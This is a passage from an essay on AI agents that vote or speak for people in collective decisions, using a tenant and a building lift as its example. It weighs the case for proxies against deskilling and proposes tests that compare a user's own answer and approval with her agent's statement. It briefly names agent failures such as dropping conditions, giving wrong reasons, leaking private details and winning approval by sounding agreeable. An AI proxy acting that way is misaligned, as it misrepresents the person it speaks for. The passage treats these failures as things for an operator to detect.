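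Better fidelity would not answer this objection, because even if an agent said exactly what the tenant would have said, she would still not have heard the engineer or had to explain herself to a neighbour who can't afford the increase.

How much she loses depends on what she would have done otherwise. She is working that evening, so without an agent she would miss the meeting and have no vote. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues for proxies because people can't study and take part in every decision that affects them, and those with less money or motivation already take part less. A proxy could vote where its user's view is clear and ask her where it isn't. Fulay and colleagues, who argue for shareholder agents, note that only 2% of eligible small investors joined a pilot in which the fund company Vanguard let them choose how it would vote their shares. An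 agent for the other 98% would mostly replace non-participation.

A little evidence also suggests that people can reconsider their views when an agent speaks for them. Participants in the 746-person experiment changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after the agents' discussion, slightly less than the 15.4 points after taking part directly. Some of that change may be ordinary inconsistency, and moving money between budget lines isn't the same as listening to a neighbour.

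The case for proxies is strongest for decisions that people would otherwise miss, and it could weaken as proxies become common. If everyone in the building has an agent, the committee may stop looking for an evening when tenants can come. AI Frontiers also warns that people could lose the habit of forming political views through discussion and start to believe the AI's account of what they think. Chwalisz and colleagues accept that handing a task to AI isn't always objectionable. Their evidence that agents would weaken citizens' abilities is also mostly indirect, since few of the tools they discuss have been tested for this effect.

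AI can help without taking the user's place. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to lower the barriers to taking part without substituting its judgement for people's own. Some assemblies in Japan use an app that questions members after an expert's talk, to help them work out what they think before their small groups meet. The tenant might be best served by an AI that summarises the engineer's evidence and asks her a few good questions during her break, before she casts the vote herself.

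### Using approval alongside a paired test

If the user does send an agent, the operator can combine approval with a paired test by asking for her own answer before showing her the agent's statement. If she saw the statement first, she might adopt the agent's answer without the operator knowing.

| The tenant's own answer | Her reaction to the agent's statement | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
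| Same as the agent's | She accepts it | The agent gave her answer in words she will stand by |
| Same as the agent's | She objects | The vote is right, but perhaps the agent dropped a condition, gave the wrong reason or revealed something private |
| Different | She accepts it | The agent failed to predict her answer, and she has either changed her mind or gone along with it |
| Different | She objects | The agent was wrong, and she wants it corrected |

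Checking approval catches a failure in the second row that a test of votes alone would have missed. But approval can't replace the paired test, as the third row shows. The tenant may adopt the agent's position, and from then on it is hers. The operator should still record a failed prediction, because the agent may be equally wrong next time, when she isn't there to be persuaded.

The operator can also check whether users' approval is informative by showing some of them statements from other people's agents. On a question that divides the tenants, half of those in the check would see their own agent's statement and half would see one from a stranger's agent, shared with the stranger's permission. Nobody would know which kind they had until afterwards. If tenants approved 90% of their own agents' statements and 85% of the strangers', their approval would be better evidence of how agreeable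 the agents sound than of whom they represent.

Any result would be an average across tenants, so it couldn't justify overruling any one of them. If the agents agree with their users 95% of the time and the tenant says that hers is wrong about the lift, the operator should withdraw that agent's vote.
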